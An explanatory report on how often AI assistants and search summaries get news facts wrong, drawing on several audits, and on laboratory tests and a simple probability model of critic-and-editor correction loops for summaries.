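Many of the false statements about office-holders were out of date. Three assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. An old article can fully support such a statement, so a critic that only compares the answer with its source may accept it.

Some answers also misdescribed news organisations. Gemini listed the Swedish public broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics, although SVT had only reported what critics thought. Of the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content, 15% misrepresented it through a significant inaccuracy.

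### Signs of improvement between two BBC rounds

The BBC had run a smaller test of the same four assistants in December 2024. According to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*, 45 BBC journalists evaluated 362 answers to 100 news questions and found significant issues in 51% of them. In the 2025 study, the comparable figure for the BBC's own questions was 37% of 237 answers.

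A drop of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but not all of it concerned factual accuracy. Significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, a difference that could be due to chance in samples this small. Gemini's rate of accuracy problems fell the most, from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. Answers that presented opinion as fact fell from 12% to 3%.

The two rounds also differed in ways that complicate the comparison. The first used paid versions of three assistants and the second used free ones, which may hide some of the progress. But to coordinate 22 broadcasters, the second round's organisers had to settle the questions earlier, so fewer questions concerned stories that were still changing, on which assistants do worst. Leaving sourcing aside, 47% of answers about the death toll in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9%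 of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The following summer, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still quoting the October 2025 figures. Those figures describe products that have since changed a good deal. The free version of ChatGPT had already moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 by the time the study came out.

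### One in nine claims in Google's search summaries

The EBU left Google's AI Overviews out of its study because they did not appear for most of its questions. Yet AI Overviews have a far larger audience than most chatbots, with 2.5 billion monthly users according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026).

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected trending American searches in 19 subject areas and used a program to enter 55,393 of them into Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026. An overview appeared for 7,583, or 14%. Searches that began with a question word such as "how" or "why" produced an overview 65% of the time.

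Xu and colleagues had too many overviews to check by hand, so they used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split each one into atomic claims, which are single facts that make sense on their own. The model replaced pronouns with names, so that "she won" became a claim about a particular person. It then compared each claim with the text of the pages the overview cited. The model acted as a critic, but no editor model repaired the claims it rejected.

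Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support, which the press reported as "one in nine". The largest group, 7.0% of all claims, appeared in none of the cited pages. For example, one overview said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on the sales site AXS, which no cited page mentioned. Another 2.7% contradicted a cited page. One overview described NASA's Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to the cited page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

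The 11% therefore measures unfaithful claims, and some of them may be true. Coachella tickets could well have been on sale through AXS.

Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. The other two verdicts were too lenient. The model was less reliable at splitting the overviews into claims. In a sample of 100 overviews, it missed about a sixth of the facts, which then went unchecked.

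A larger uncertainty comes from the social media and video sites that the program skipped, such as Facebook and YouTube, which overviews often cite. If those pages supported every rejected claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Pages with live information, such as weather forecasts, may also have changed by the time the program fetched them, so a correct claim could look invented. Xu and colleagues therefore treat their combined rate for missing and contradicted claims as a ceiling, and the true rate of unsupported claims is probably between 5% and 11%.

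Google responded that overviews sometimes draw on several pages. That explains little of the result, because the checker compared each claim with all the cited pages it could read. If a claim came from a page that the overview did not cite, the reader still has no way to check it.

Claims about politics were supported more often than average, at 94%. But overviews appeared for only 7.5% of political searches, which left 162 overviews to examine. Xu and colleagues also found that the credibility of the cited sites had little to do with how well the overview represented them. Reputable sources alone would not solve the problem, just as the BBC's accurate headlines did not prevent Apple's false alerts.

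### Answers that change from day to day

The EBU study and the search-summary study both captured a system's answer at one moment. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, instead asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its fact checkers and data scientists annotated the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Civic responsibility covers whether an answer about a democratic question is balanced and avoids amplifying misinformation. Full Fact published the project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, in 2026.

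Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions, on subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. But chatbots sometimes presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied throughout. In a few cases, the answer to the same question changed significantly over time, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

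The benchmark asks its questions daily and so collects many answers, but they cover only 22 questions, which are most useful for judging information that British residents might need. Its main contribution is showing that one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct. Someone who searches for their own name and finds no errors cannot assume that an employer will see the same text a week later.

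A separate Full Fact analysis collected individual errors, some of which concerned named organisations. The chatbot Grok falsely claimed that a rally video shared by London's Metropolitan Police was footage of a 2020 protest, implying that the police had misled the public. Like the cases in the previous section, these examples can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur.

### Chatbots, search results and propaganda

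NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks online falsehoods, tried to provoke errors. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the falsehood was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

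In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots, and NPR collected links from four search engines and search summaries from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the premise or its sources accurately somewhere in the text, and reached the right conclusion. NPR checked the central claim of each answer against NewsGuard's fact-checks but did not verify every sentence.

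Chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. Search summaries did so less often, but still in more than half of cases. Google's summaries usually succeeded, Bing's usually failed, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing produced a summary for fewer than half the questions, so its poor result is based on at most 14 answers.

NPR also compared these tools with an ordinary page of search results, counting as failures only answers that did nothing to challenge the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than the search results, and search summaries failed more often. However, NPR judged the search results leniently, since a page passed if even one relevant link did not repeat the falsehood uncritically, whether or not anybody would have clicked on it. This leniency makes the chatbots' advantage more impressive and may explain part of the summaries' higher failure rate.

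Google called the questions "rare" and objected that many of the answers counted as failures contained useful context and links. The objection about rarity is fair, since the test was not a sample of ordinary searches. The objection about context is harder to accept when the useful part comes late in the answer. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers said to have stayed illegally in France, Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites had circulated a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI's answer did not include the caveat that no official confirmation had been found until the sixth paragraph.

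NewsGuard (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year before, partly because they answered more questions. According to NewsGuard figures quoted by the EBU, the chatbots declined to respond in 31% of cases in August 2024 and in none a year later. Among the questions they answered, the rate of false claims therefore rose from about 26% to 35%.

The 35% is not directly comparable with the 2026 results, so the difference between them does not show how much chatbots have improved. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that its regular audits test each claim in the month it is spreading, before much reliable reporting exists. Some of the stories in the NPR test were seven months old, which gave fact-checkers time to publish articles that a chatbot could find.

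### Why nobody should average these rates

The audits agree on several points. The EBU and Full Fact both give examples of out-of-date information. The EBU, Full Fact, and Xu and colleagues all found claims that readers could not trace to a source. Assistants also did better on simple, settled facts than on developing stories. These patterns recur across different raters and products, so they are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

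| Audit | Questions | Who rated the text | Unit | When the answers date from | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | 30 common news questions | 271 journalists | Answer | May and June 2025 | 45% with any significant issue, 20% with one of accuracy |
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending American searches | A language model, with human checks on samples | Claim | March and April 2026 | 11% unsupported |
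| Full Fact | 22 questions, repeated daily | Fact checkers and data scientists | Answer | Ten weeks in 2026 | Mixed, with recurring weaknesses |
| NPR and NewsGuard | 30 questions about 15 false stories | NPR's journalists | Answer, on its central claim | July 2026 | About three-quarters debunked by chatbots |

The error rate for the same text can differ several-fold depending on whether claims or whole overviews are counted. Xu and colleagues found that 11% of claims lacked support, but in their data 58% of overviews contained at least one such claim. The second figure is higher because an overview contains about 13 claims on average. If every overview had exactly 13 claims and the errors fell at random, only about 22% of overviews would be free of them. The actual figure was 42%, because errors cluster in some overviews. If an overview counts as faulty only when fewer than half its claims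 have support, the rate drops to 2.7%.

An audit can count errors by claim or by answer, and the better unit depends on who is using the result. Suppose a search summary makes 12 correct claims about the fictional Westmere Hospital and one false claim, that detectives arrested its finance director, Ruth Amble. The error rate is 8% by claim and 100% by answer. The answer is the better unit for Amble, because the 12 correct claims do not help her. An engineer comparing two versions of the software may learn more from counting claims.

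The audits also use different tests of truth. A search summary that accurately repeats a Russian state website would pass the check by Xu and colleagues, because the cited page supports it, but fail NPR's. This may be why search summaries look fairly good on politics in one audit and poor on propaganda in the other. Averaging the two results would mix faithfulness to sources with factual accuracy, and ordinary searches with questions that researchers designed to mislead. Laboratory tests in which a model summarises one supplied article also produce different rates.

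### Little-known people and undisclosed checks

None of the audits reports how often claims about named people or organisations were false. The EBU's accuracy criterion covers names, numbers and dates, but its results do not separate them. Xu and colleagues sort claims by the kind of support they have. Their published data could perhaps fill the gap, since each claim gives its subject's full name. Another researcher could pick out the claims about people and organisations and count how many describe something damaging, such as a crime or a dismissal.

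Even that would mostly cover famous people. Over half of the trending searches concerned sport, and the EBU's questions were about people like Trump, Zelensky and Musk, whom thousands of articles describe. Searches for a regional musician such as Ashley MacIsaac rarely trend, and nobody has audited a sample of them. The error rate for less prominent people may well be higher. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, whom NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when reliable sources are scarce. But Wack studied disputed stories, and the pattern might not hold for mistaken identity.

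The audits also don't cover summaries of phone notifications. These summaries are probably unique to each phone, so an audit would need volunteers to share both the summaries and the original notifications.

Companies can also change how their products respond to the questions used in an audit. After NPR shared the failed questions with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing summaries for them, and Google had also updated some of its answers. These changes help people who type the same questions, but a second test using those questions would overstate the improvement for people who ask anything else.

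The most important missing information for judging post-editing is what happened to a text before the auditors saw it. Google has said that overviews appear when it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses", which implies some kind of filter, but it does not publish the criteria. The companies have not disclosed whether a critic examined the audited answers, or how many drafts it rejected. An 11% rate of unsupported claims could come from drafts with a 22% rate and a correction loop that repaired half of the unsupported claims, or equally from drafts with an 11% rate that nothing had checked. Telling these apart requires access to the drafts as well as the published text, and outside auditors can see only the published text.

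## Laboratory tests of automatic correction

In a laboratory, researchers have both the article and the uncorrected draft, so they can count the errors that a correction removes and the errors it adds. Their tests show that automatic correction often makes summaries more faithful but leaves many of them faulty. Human judges found that 89 of 292 summaries were still inconsistent with the article after Lee, Li and Ouyang's correction loop, under the best of three sets of instructions. Older and weaker programs had written those summaries, and recent models make far fewer mistakes when summarising an article they are given.

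### Error rates with a supplied article

Vectara, which sells AI search and chatbot tools to businesses, ranks language models by how often their summaries distort a text or add to it. In late 2025 it replaced its 1,000 test documents with more than 7,700 longer and harder ones. Each model is asked to summarise a passage in at most a fifth of its length, using only what the passage contains. Vectara's own detector then scores the summary from 0 to 1, and the company counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination.

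Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Several models with stronger reputations did worse. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 all exceeded 10%, and the then newly released Gemini 3 Pro reached 13.6%. These models reason at length before answering, which may lead them to draw inferences that the passage doesn't quite support, even though the instruction forbids this. The ranking does not test that explanation.

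The easier test had produced much lower error rates. Its documents were short and came mostly from the CNN/Daily Mail collection of news articles, according to SourcePulse's *hallucination-leaderboard by vectara*. A copy of the results from August 2025 on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, shows the leading models at between 0.6% and 1.1%. About half the passages in the new test are complex, including one from a technical manual on how an electronic device starts up. Error rates rose with length and complexity, so the older figures are probably a better guide to short news stories.

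Xu and colleagues found at least one unsupported claim in 58% of Google's search summaries, a far higher rate than any of these. Summarising one supplied text is easier than writing a search summary, and the two studies used different checkers, which may account for part of the gap.

Vectara has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells both the detector that produces the scores and a program that corrects hallucinations. Its announcement of the new ranking ends by recommending both products. One of its own models came fifth in the August 2025 table. The test passages are private, which prevents developers from training on them but also means that outsiders cannot check the detector's classifications. At these low rates, a small flaw in the detector could greatly distort the scores. If it wrongly flagged 2% of faithful summaries, more than half of the summaries counted in a 3.3%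 hallucination rate would be false alarms.

Results on Google's FACTS benchmark are worse. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62% to 70% on keeping to a supplied document. That part of the benchmark covers requests other than plain summaries, so the remaining 30% to 38% is not a summarising error rate. Google is also ranking its own products against its competitors'. The article is itself a machine-written summary, lightly edited by people, and carries a warning that it may contain errors, so Google's paper is a better source for the exact scores.

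### Correctors trained on damaged summaries

Early correctors worked on much worse drafts. Huang and colleagues cite research from 2019 and 2020 in which up to 30% of machine-written summaries were inconsistent with the article. To train a program to repair them, researchers needed pairs of summaries, one faulty and one correct. Few such pairs existed, so Cao, Dong and colleagues made their own by damaging good summaries (*Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models*, 2020).

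Cao and colleagues started with the summaries that accompany CNN and Daily Mail articles. In 30% of them, they swapped a name, number, date or pronoun for another of the same kind. In one summary, they changed the number of people who fell ill on a cruise ship from 100 to 95, the article's count for passengers alone. They then trained BART, a language model that had already learned to restore damaged text, to turn each altered summary back into the original.

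The corrector exactly restored 62% of 5,780 new damaged summaries, but it did much worse on mistakes made by real summarisation systems. Cao and colleagues ran it on 503 machine-written summaries, 62 of which were faulty, and read the results themselves. The corrector fixed 11 of the 62 faulty summaries and left 43 unchanged. It also introduced errors into 5 of the 441 faithful ones.

In one case, the corrector fixed a draft that listed Valerie Braham among the 17 people killed in the January 2015 attacks in Paris. She was alive, and the article quoted her. Her husband, Philippe, was the one killed, and the corrector replaced her name with his, the kind of swap it had been trained to make.

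Another draft needed a bigger change. Militants had killed 147 people, including 142 students, and left 19 others in critical condition. The draft listed all 147 as being in critical condition. The corrector changed 147 to 19 but kept the count of students, so the new version listed 19 people in critical condition, "including 142 students".

The few summaries that the corrector spoiled would matter more today. If a modern summariser produced 1,000 summaries, 30 of them faulty, and this corrector performed as it did in 2020, it would fix about 5 of the 30 and spoil about 11 of the other 970. That would leave about 36 faulty summaries, up from 30.

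### Replacing names and deleting them

*Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes a narrower approach, a program called RFEC that corrects names and numbers. RFEC finds the sentences in the article that most resemble the summary, estimates how likely each name or number in the summary is to be wrong, and replaces the doubtful ones with the best candidates from those sentences. It ran more than four times as fast as a BART corrector because it did not have to regenerate the summary.

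RFEC repaired about 91% of artificial errors but only 7 of the same 62 real ones, and it introduced errors into 2 faithful summaries. It cannot fix a predicate error. In "Detectives charged Ruth Amble", from the invented hospital story, the name is right and the verb is wrong, so RFEC has nothing to replace. It can also miss the right replacement. One error remained because the software that lists names and places had not recognised the correct words, "the front porch", as a place.

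Replacement also fails when the article contains no correct name or figure to substitute for an invented one. *Improving Factual Consistency in Summarization with Compression-Based Post-Editing* (Fabbri, Choubey and colleagues, 2022) introduces CompEdit, a program for removing such details. It marks names and figures that don't occur in the article, and a model then writes a shorter sentence without them. One draft gave the oil price for much of 2015 as $28 a barrel, a figure that was not in the article. CompEdit wrote only that prices had "languished for much of the year".

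Fabbri and colleagues tested CompEdit on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. CompEdit raised the share of names and figures in the summaries that also occurred in the article from 62% to 80%. But it often left in names of world leaders whom the article did not mention, so it might also have missed Rafael Nadal's name in Apple's false alert. It would also leave "Detectives arrested Ruth Amble last month" unchanged, because Amble's name occurs in the article.

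Three of these teams used the same 503 summaries, which allows a rough comparison.

| Correction | Faulty summaries out of 503 |
|---|---|
| None | 62 |
| Cao and colleagues: rewriting, learned from artificial swaps | 56 |
| Lee, Park and colleagues: replacing names and numbers | 57 |
| Fabbri and colleagues: rewriting with ReDRESS, then deleting with CompEdit | 30 |

The result in the last row is due more to ReDRESS, an earlier program that rewrites more freely, than to CompEdit. CompEdit was needed for only 2.5% of the summaries ReDRESS had edited. Freer rewriting seems to explain the difference, though each team assessed its own system and may have judged borderline cases differently.

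### Training on more realistic mistakes

In *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization via Post-Editing* (2022), Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues suspected that simple swaps were too unlike real mistakes. To make more realistic training examples, they hid a phrase in a good summary and used a language model to generate replacements. The model's top choices were usually right, so they used those ranked between fifth and fifteenth. These read well, and in a check of 500 examples more than 90% were wrong. The hidden phrase could be a verb as well as a name, so they could also train their corrector, FactEdit, on predicate errors.

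FactEdit's benefit depended heavily on which program had written the draft. With an older summariser on XSum, the share of summaries that an automatic checker accepted rose from 6% to 40%. With BART, a better summariser, it rose from 20.0% to 20.1%. FactEdit also helped less with XSum summaries containing material that could not be confirmed from the article. Acceptance of these rose by only about 2 percentage points, compared with about 13 for summaries with a wrong name or verb.

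The human evidence for FactEdit is limited. Two people rated 20 corrected summaries and gave FactEdit an average of 3.3 out of 5 for factuality, against 3.1 for the corrector by Cao and colleagues. FactEdit can add new errors and often rewrites summaries that were already correct. Balachandran and colleagues therefore recommend screening drafts with a separate detector and checking the corrected version before use.

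### The 2025 test of a correction loop

These correctors made only one attempt to repair each summary, even if it failed. In January 2025, Lee, Li and Ouyang published a test of a loop that could make up to five attempts. They also used general-purpose language models with written instructions instead of training a special corrector.

The critic received the article and the summary, along with two worked examples, and scored the summary from 1 (unfaithful) to 5 (faithful). Any summary that scored below 5 went to the editor model. Lee and colleagues tried accepting summaries that scored 4, but the final summaries were less faithful. The same language model served as critic and editor in separate sessions, and no round had access to earlier rounds. When the critic and editor model shared a session, the editor model left many more faulty summaries unchanged.

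Lee and colleagues wrote four prompts for the editor model. In the plain prompt, they asked it to make the summary more consistent with the article. In the others, they asked it first to identify the faulty words, to name the type of error from FRANK's list, or to do both.

The summaries came from two collections, FRANK and DeFacto. FRANK includes summaries of CNN, Daily Mail and BBC articles. DeFacto contains summaries for which people explained the mistakes and wrote corrected versions. Lee and colleagues ran the loop with two older Google models and two open models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used GPT-4 for a smaller test with human judges.

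The critic's score was its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries it rejected and the share of faithful summaries it accepted. Tossing a coin would score 0.50. Using the five-point scale, the four models scored between 0.65 and 0.75. Llama 3.3 did best, with 0.75 on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 0.74 on the BBC ones. An older specialised checker called DAE scored 0.84 on the BBC summaries, so a general-purpose model was not always the best critic available.

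A critic's balanced accuracy does not determine what share of faulty summaries it misses. A critic scoring 0.75 might miss 25% of faulty summaries and wrongly reject 25% of faithful ones, or it might miss 10% and wrongly reject 40%. The second critic would be safer for the people in the news but would send many more faithful summaries for rewriting.

### Changed summaries and corrected summaries

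Lee and colleagues report an "editing success rate" of up to 98.75% on DeFacto, with Llama 3.3. This is the share of faulty summaries that the editor model changed, whether or not the new version was right. Changing "Detectives charged Ruth Amble" to "Detectives jailed Ruth Amble" would count as a success.

The rate is still useful for spotting correctors that hardly do anything, such as CompEdit, which changed only 6% of the faulty summaries in DeFacto. But a corrector that changes many summaries may still leave any number of errors, and only a comparison with the article can show how many.

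In the GPT-4 test, after the loop had finished, two people judged whether each of 292 summaries from FRANK was consistent with its article.

| What the editor model did before rewriting | Summaries still inconsistent, out of 292 |
|---|---|
| Identified the faulty words | 101 (35%) |
| Named the type of error | 132 (45%) |
| Did both | 89 (30%) |

Even the best prompt left an error rate of 30%, and the result was almost the same for both groups of news articles. Lee and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it had looked strongest in a pilot test, so the weaker models would probably have left more errors. They do not report how many summaries were faulty before editing, so readers cannot work out what share of the faults the loop repaired.

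The automatic scores improved, some only slightly. Llama 3.3 with the combined prompt raised FRANK summaries from 2.43 to 3.75 on QAFactEval, which compares answers to questions about the summary and the article. On DAE, the same summaries rose only from 0.795 to 0.808. On DeFacto, Llama's corrections scored higher than the human-written ones on QAFactEval (2.67 against 2.55) but lower on DAE. QAFactEval may measure something besides faithfulness, which is a more likely explanation for Llama's higher score than that it edits better than people do.

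Lee and colleagues report that summaries improved by about 50% between the first round of correction and the last, based mainly on QAFactEval scores. Many summaries still scored poorly after one edit but improved in later rounds. Most passed the critic's check by the fourth round, and only a handful needed a fifth. The number of rounds was not clearly related to how many errors a summary started with, so a designer can't save time by giving drafts with a single mistake only one round.

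### Locating the mistake

Asking the editor model to identify the faulty words improved its rewriting, even though it often picked the wrong ones. Lee and colleagues tested this with Mixtral on the BBC summaries. The words Mixtral picked overlapped poorly with those that human annotators had marked, scoring 0.31 where a perfect match is 1. Giving Mixtral the annotators' markings instead was no more useful overall. The QAFactEval score rose slightly, from 2.71 to 2.75, but two other automatic scores fell.

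Lee and colleagues conclude that looking for the error matters more than finding the exact words. That may be right, but the human markings may also have contained little information. In one published example, the annotators marked the entire sentence, so an editor model could learn from the marking only that something in the sentence was wrong.

Better explanations of the mistake seem to help. Lee and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues, who created DeFacto. In that experiment, people had already identified the faulty summaries, and GPT-3.5 only had to rewrite them. When the prompt also included a person's instructions for the correction, GPT-3.5's versions scored about as well as human-written ones and were much closer to them in wording. Even that old model could make a correction once someone had worked out what it should be. Working that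 out was harder, and in a correction loop a model has to do it.

Naming the error type was most useful for predicate, entity and out-of-article errors. For these, the combined prompt did better on all three automatic scores than the prompt that asked only for the faulty words. However, the comparison included only summaries for which the model had named the type correctly, which favours the combined prompt. The other types came up too rarely to judge.

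### A football club and a passport bill

Lee and colleagues published the full editing history of two summaries edited by Mixtral. The first summary had mixed up two English football clubs. Dagenham & Redbridge had lost to Leyton Orient and dropped into the National League, but the draft stated that Leyton Orient had lost and been relegated.

| Round | What the new version claimed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Dagenham & Redbridge beat Leyton Orient and kept their hopes of survival alive |
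| 2 | Dagenham & Redbridge lost, but other results kept their hopes alive |
| 3 | Dagenham & Redbridge lost and went down, but their hopes were somehow still alive |
| 4 | Dagenham & Redbridge lost and went down, after two goals had briefly raised hopes of a comeback |

The first rewrite removed the false claim that one club had been relegated, but added a false claim that the other had won. It read well, so a system limited to one round would have published it. The second rewrite reversed the result, and the third added the relegation but contradicted itself. The critic accepted the fourth. Lee and colleagues present this as a success, and the final version is much better than the draft, though it no longer mentions Leyton Orient.

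In the second history, the draft claimed that the lower house of Russia's parliament had approved a bill allowing Russia to issue new passports to its citizens. The human annotators had marked the word "parliament" as the error. The editor model left that word unchanged and instead rewrote the end of the sentence to say that Russia could quickly give passports to Ukrainians, particularly Russian speakers facing a "brown threat".

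That phrase compares Ukraine's new leaders to the fascists of the Second World War, who wore brown uniforms. It seems to come from a quotation in the article. The summary presented the accusation as fact because it neither put the whole claim in quotation marks nor named a speaker.

The second round removed the "brown threat" and added a remark about pro-Russian feeling in Crimea. The third attributed the bill to a party, A Just Russia, and listed several conditions that applicants would not have to meet. The QAFactEval score fell from 3.86 after the first round to 3.49 after the second and 1.53 after the third. The critic accepted the third version, which Lee and colleagues judge wrong. They warn that "there is no guarantee that every edited summary is completely factual", and that misleading statements could harm the people and organisations concerned.

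Keeping the version with the best QAFactEval score would not have solved the problem. It would have selected the one with the "brown threat".

### Newer models and separate checkers

The 30% residual error rate is not an estimate for products in use today. FRANK's summaries came from systems that were already old in 2025, and only about a fifth of the BBC summaries were faithful, according to Balachandran and colleagues. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no summaries written by large language models. They needed collections in which people had already marked the errors, and those contained older summaries.

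The correcting models have also improved. In the experiment, balanced accuracy on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries was 0.65 for text-bison-001, a Google model from 2023, and 0.75 for Llama 3.3, released in December 2024. Today's leading models are much more capable than either and would probably correct the football story in fewer rounds.

But the drafts that correction systems now receive are also harder to improve. Balachandran and colleagues note that better summarisers get fewer names and verbs wrong, and that more of their errors are in how statements connect. These are the coreference and discourse link errors that Lee and colleagues saw too rarely to assess. A correction loop that fixes many of an old summariser's crude mistakes may achieve much less on the few subtle ones that a new summariser makes.

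Faithful drafts are also a much larger share of the total. Suppose 3% of 1,000 drafts are faulty, and a critic correctly judges 75% of the faulty drafts and 75% of the faithful ones. It would send about 22 faulty drafts to the editor model, along with more than 240 faithful ones. Each unnecessary rewrite could add an error. For a modern summariser, a critic that rarely rejects faithful drafts may matter as much as a skilful editor model.

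A separate checker can reduce this damage. When Balachandran and colleagues had FactEdit rewrite every summary from a fairly good summariser, the share that DAE accepted fell from 82.3% to 79.4%. When a different checker, FactCC, first picked out the suspicious summaries and FactEdit rewrote only those, the share rose to 82.9%. With BART's summaries, screening raised the share from 78.9% to 81.7%. But another summariser copied so much of its text from the article that DAE accepted 93.1% of its summaries before editing, and editing lowered that share with or without FactCC.

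A second checker and extra rounds also take time. On the DeFacto summaries, CompEdit finished in 1.3 hours on a single graphics processor, while the loop with Llama 3.3 took 32 hours on four. Current hardware is faster, but a long loop is still hard to run while somebody waits for a search summary.

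## Why a correction loop cannot guarantee a factual summary

A correction loop releases any summary its critic accepts. If the critic accepts even a small share of faulty summaries, those reach readers, and extra rounds can't help because the loop has already stopped. Better models let fewer errors through, but eliminating them would take a critic that catches every discrepancy between a summary and its source. Even that critic would accept a summary that accurately repeats a mistake in the source.

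### The residual error rate

A simple model of the loop uses four probabilities. The values below are illustrative, and the 90% chance of catching a fault is higher than the critics tested by Lee and colleagues achieved.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| s | The critic catches a faulty draft | 0.9 |
| r | The editor model repairs a faulty draft | 0.7 |
| f | The critic wrongly rejects a good draft | 0.1 |
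| b | The editor model spoils a good draft | 0.05 |

A good draft here means a faithful one, and the miss rate is 1 − s, or 10%.

Let x be the chance that a faulty draft is still faulty when it leaves the loop, and y the chance that a good draft leaves faulty. A faulty draft can escape in two ways. The critic may miss the fault, with probability 1 − s, which ends the loop. Otherwise the critic catches it and the editor model rewrites it. If the rewrite fails, the draft is faulty as before and again has a chance x of leaving that way. If the rewrite succeeds, the draft is now good and its chance is y. Therefore:

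x = (1 − s) + s((1 − r)x + ry)

A good draft is at risk only if the critic wrongly rejects it. The editor model then either spoils it or leaves it good, and it goes back to the critic:

y = f(bx + (1 − b)y)

With the values in the table, the second equation becomes y = 0.005x + 0.095y, so y is about 0.0055x. Substituting this into the first equation gives x = 0.1 + 0.27x + 0.0035x, so x is about 0.138 and y about 0.0008. If 20% of drafts start out faulty, the residual error rate is 0.2 × 0.138 + 0.8 × 0.0008, or about 2.8%. Out of a million summaries, about 28,000 would still be faulty after correction, down from 200,000 before it.

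The first equation also shows why more rounds cannot solve the problem. Everything after (1 − s) is zero or more, so x can never fall below the miss rate. Even an editor model that repaired every fault the critic caught and introduced no new ones would leave x at 0.1 and the residual error rate at 2.0%. If the critic caught every fault, x would fall to zero given enough rounds, even with a fairly unreliable editor model.

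These equations allow unlimited rounds, though most of the benefit comes in the early ones. A real system stops after a fixed number of rewrites and may then release the latest version without checking it.

| Maximum number of rewrites | Faulty summaries per million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200,000 |
| 1 | 78,000 |
| 2 | 42,000 |
| 3 | 32,000 |
| 5 | 28,500 |
| No limit | 28,100 |

A system could instead withhold every draft that the critic rejects, without rewriting any. It would release 740,000 of the million summaries, and 20,000 of those, or 2.7%, would be faulty. In this example, rewriting lets the operator publish the other 260,000 summaries too, but it does not make the published summaries any more reliable than filtering does.

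### The same limit in other tasks

Code generation has the same limit. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines systems that keep generating computer code until it passes a set of tests. Incomplete tests let some wrong programs pass, and generating more programs doesn't change that. The researchers generated at least 200 solutions per task and subtracted points for each wrong program that passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten. When the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the reward for a right one, the best number for a weak model could be zero.

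A draft summary that passes only at the fifth attempt probably deserves more suspicion than one that passes at the first. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and wrong solutions to hard tasks are more likely to pass. The same may be true of summaries. The four-number model does not capture this effect because it uses the same probabilities in every round.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, analysed a loop without a critic, in which a model answers the same question again each round. Accuracy approaches a ceiling that depends only on how often the model keeps a right answer and how often it fixes a wrong one, regardless of its starting accuracy. Their predicted accuracy curves closely matched the results over five rounds for various models on tasks such as arithmetic and general knowledge.

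Suppose the editor model in the example rewrote every summary in every round, keeping 95% of the good ones good and repairing 70% of the faulty ones. Accuracy would settle at 93.3% by the formula that Yang and colleagues derived, leaving 6.7% of summaries faulty. That would be an improvement for an old summariser with 20% faulty drafts, but it would more than double the number of faulty summaries from a modern one with 3%. With the critic in place, even though it misses one fault in ten, the same modern summariser would end up with about 0.5% of its summaries faulty, or 4,900 in a million.

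### Errors that a critic rarely catches

Some errors are harder to detect than others, a difference the model has so far left out. If a summary says "Detectives charged Ruth Amble" and the article says they only questioned her, a critic comparing the two can find the conflicting verbs. A search summary that merges two people with the same name may contain no such conflict with its sources.

If the critic catches only 30% of such errors and the other values stay the same, about 77% of them survive the loop, compared with 14% of ordinary errors.

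If one in ten faulty drafts contains a hard error of this kind, the residual error rate rises from 2.8% to about 4.1%, and 38% of the faulty summaries that readers see contain a hard error. Because the loop has removed most of the easy errors and left the hard ones, running the finished summaries through the same critic again would achieve less than the first check did.

The average is also a poor estimate of a particular person's risk. Somebody with an unusual name and a long public record might face a risk well below 4.1%. Ashley MacIsaac, who says Google's summary attributed another man's convictions to him, would face a much higher risk, and would face it again each time somebody searched for him.

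### Shared blind spots

The critic's chance of catching an error also depends on which model made the error. A language model learns from its training text which statements usually go together. If those associations lead it to write "arrested" where the article has "questioned", a critic with the same training has the same associations and may give "arrested" just as high a probability. In the loop that Lee and colleagues tested, the same model wrote and criticised the summaries.

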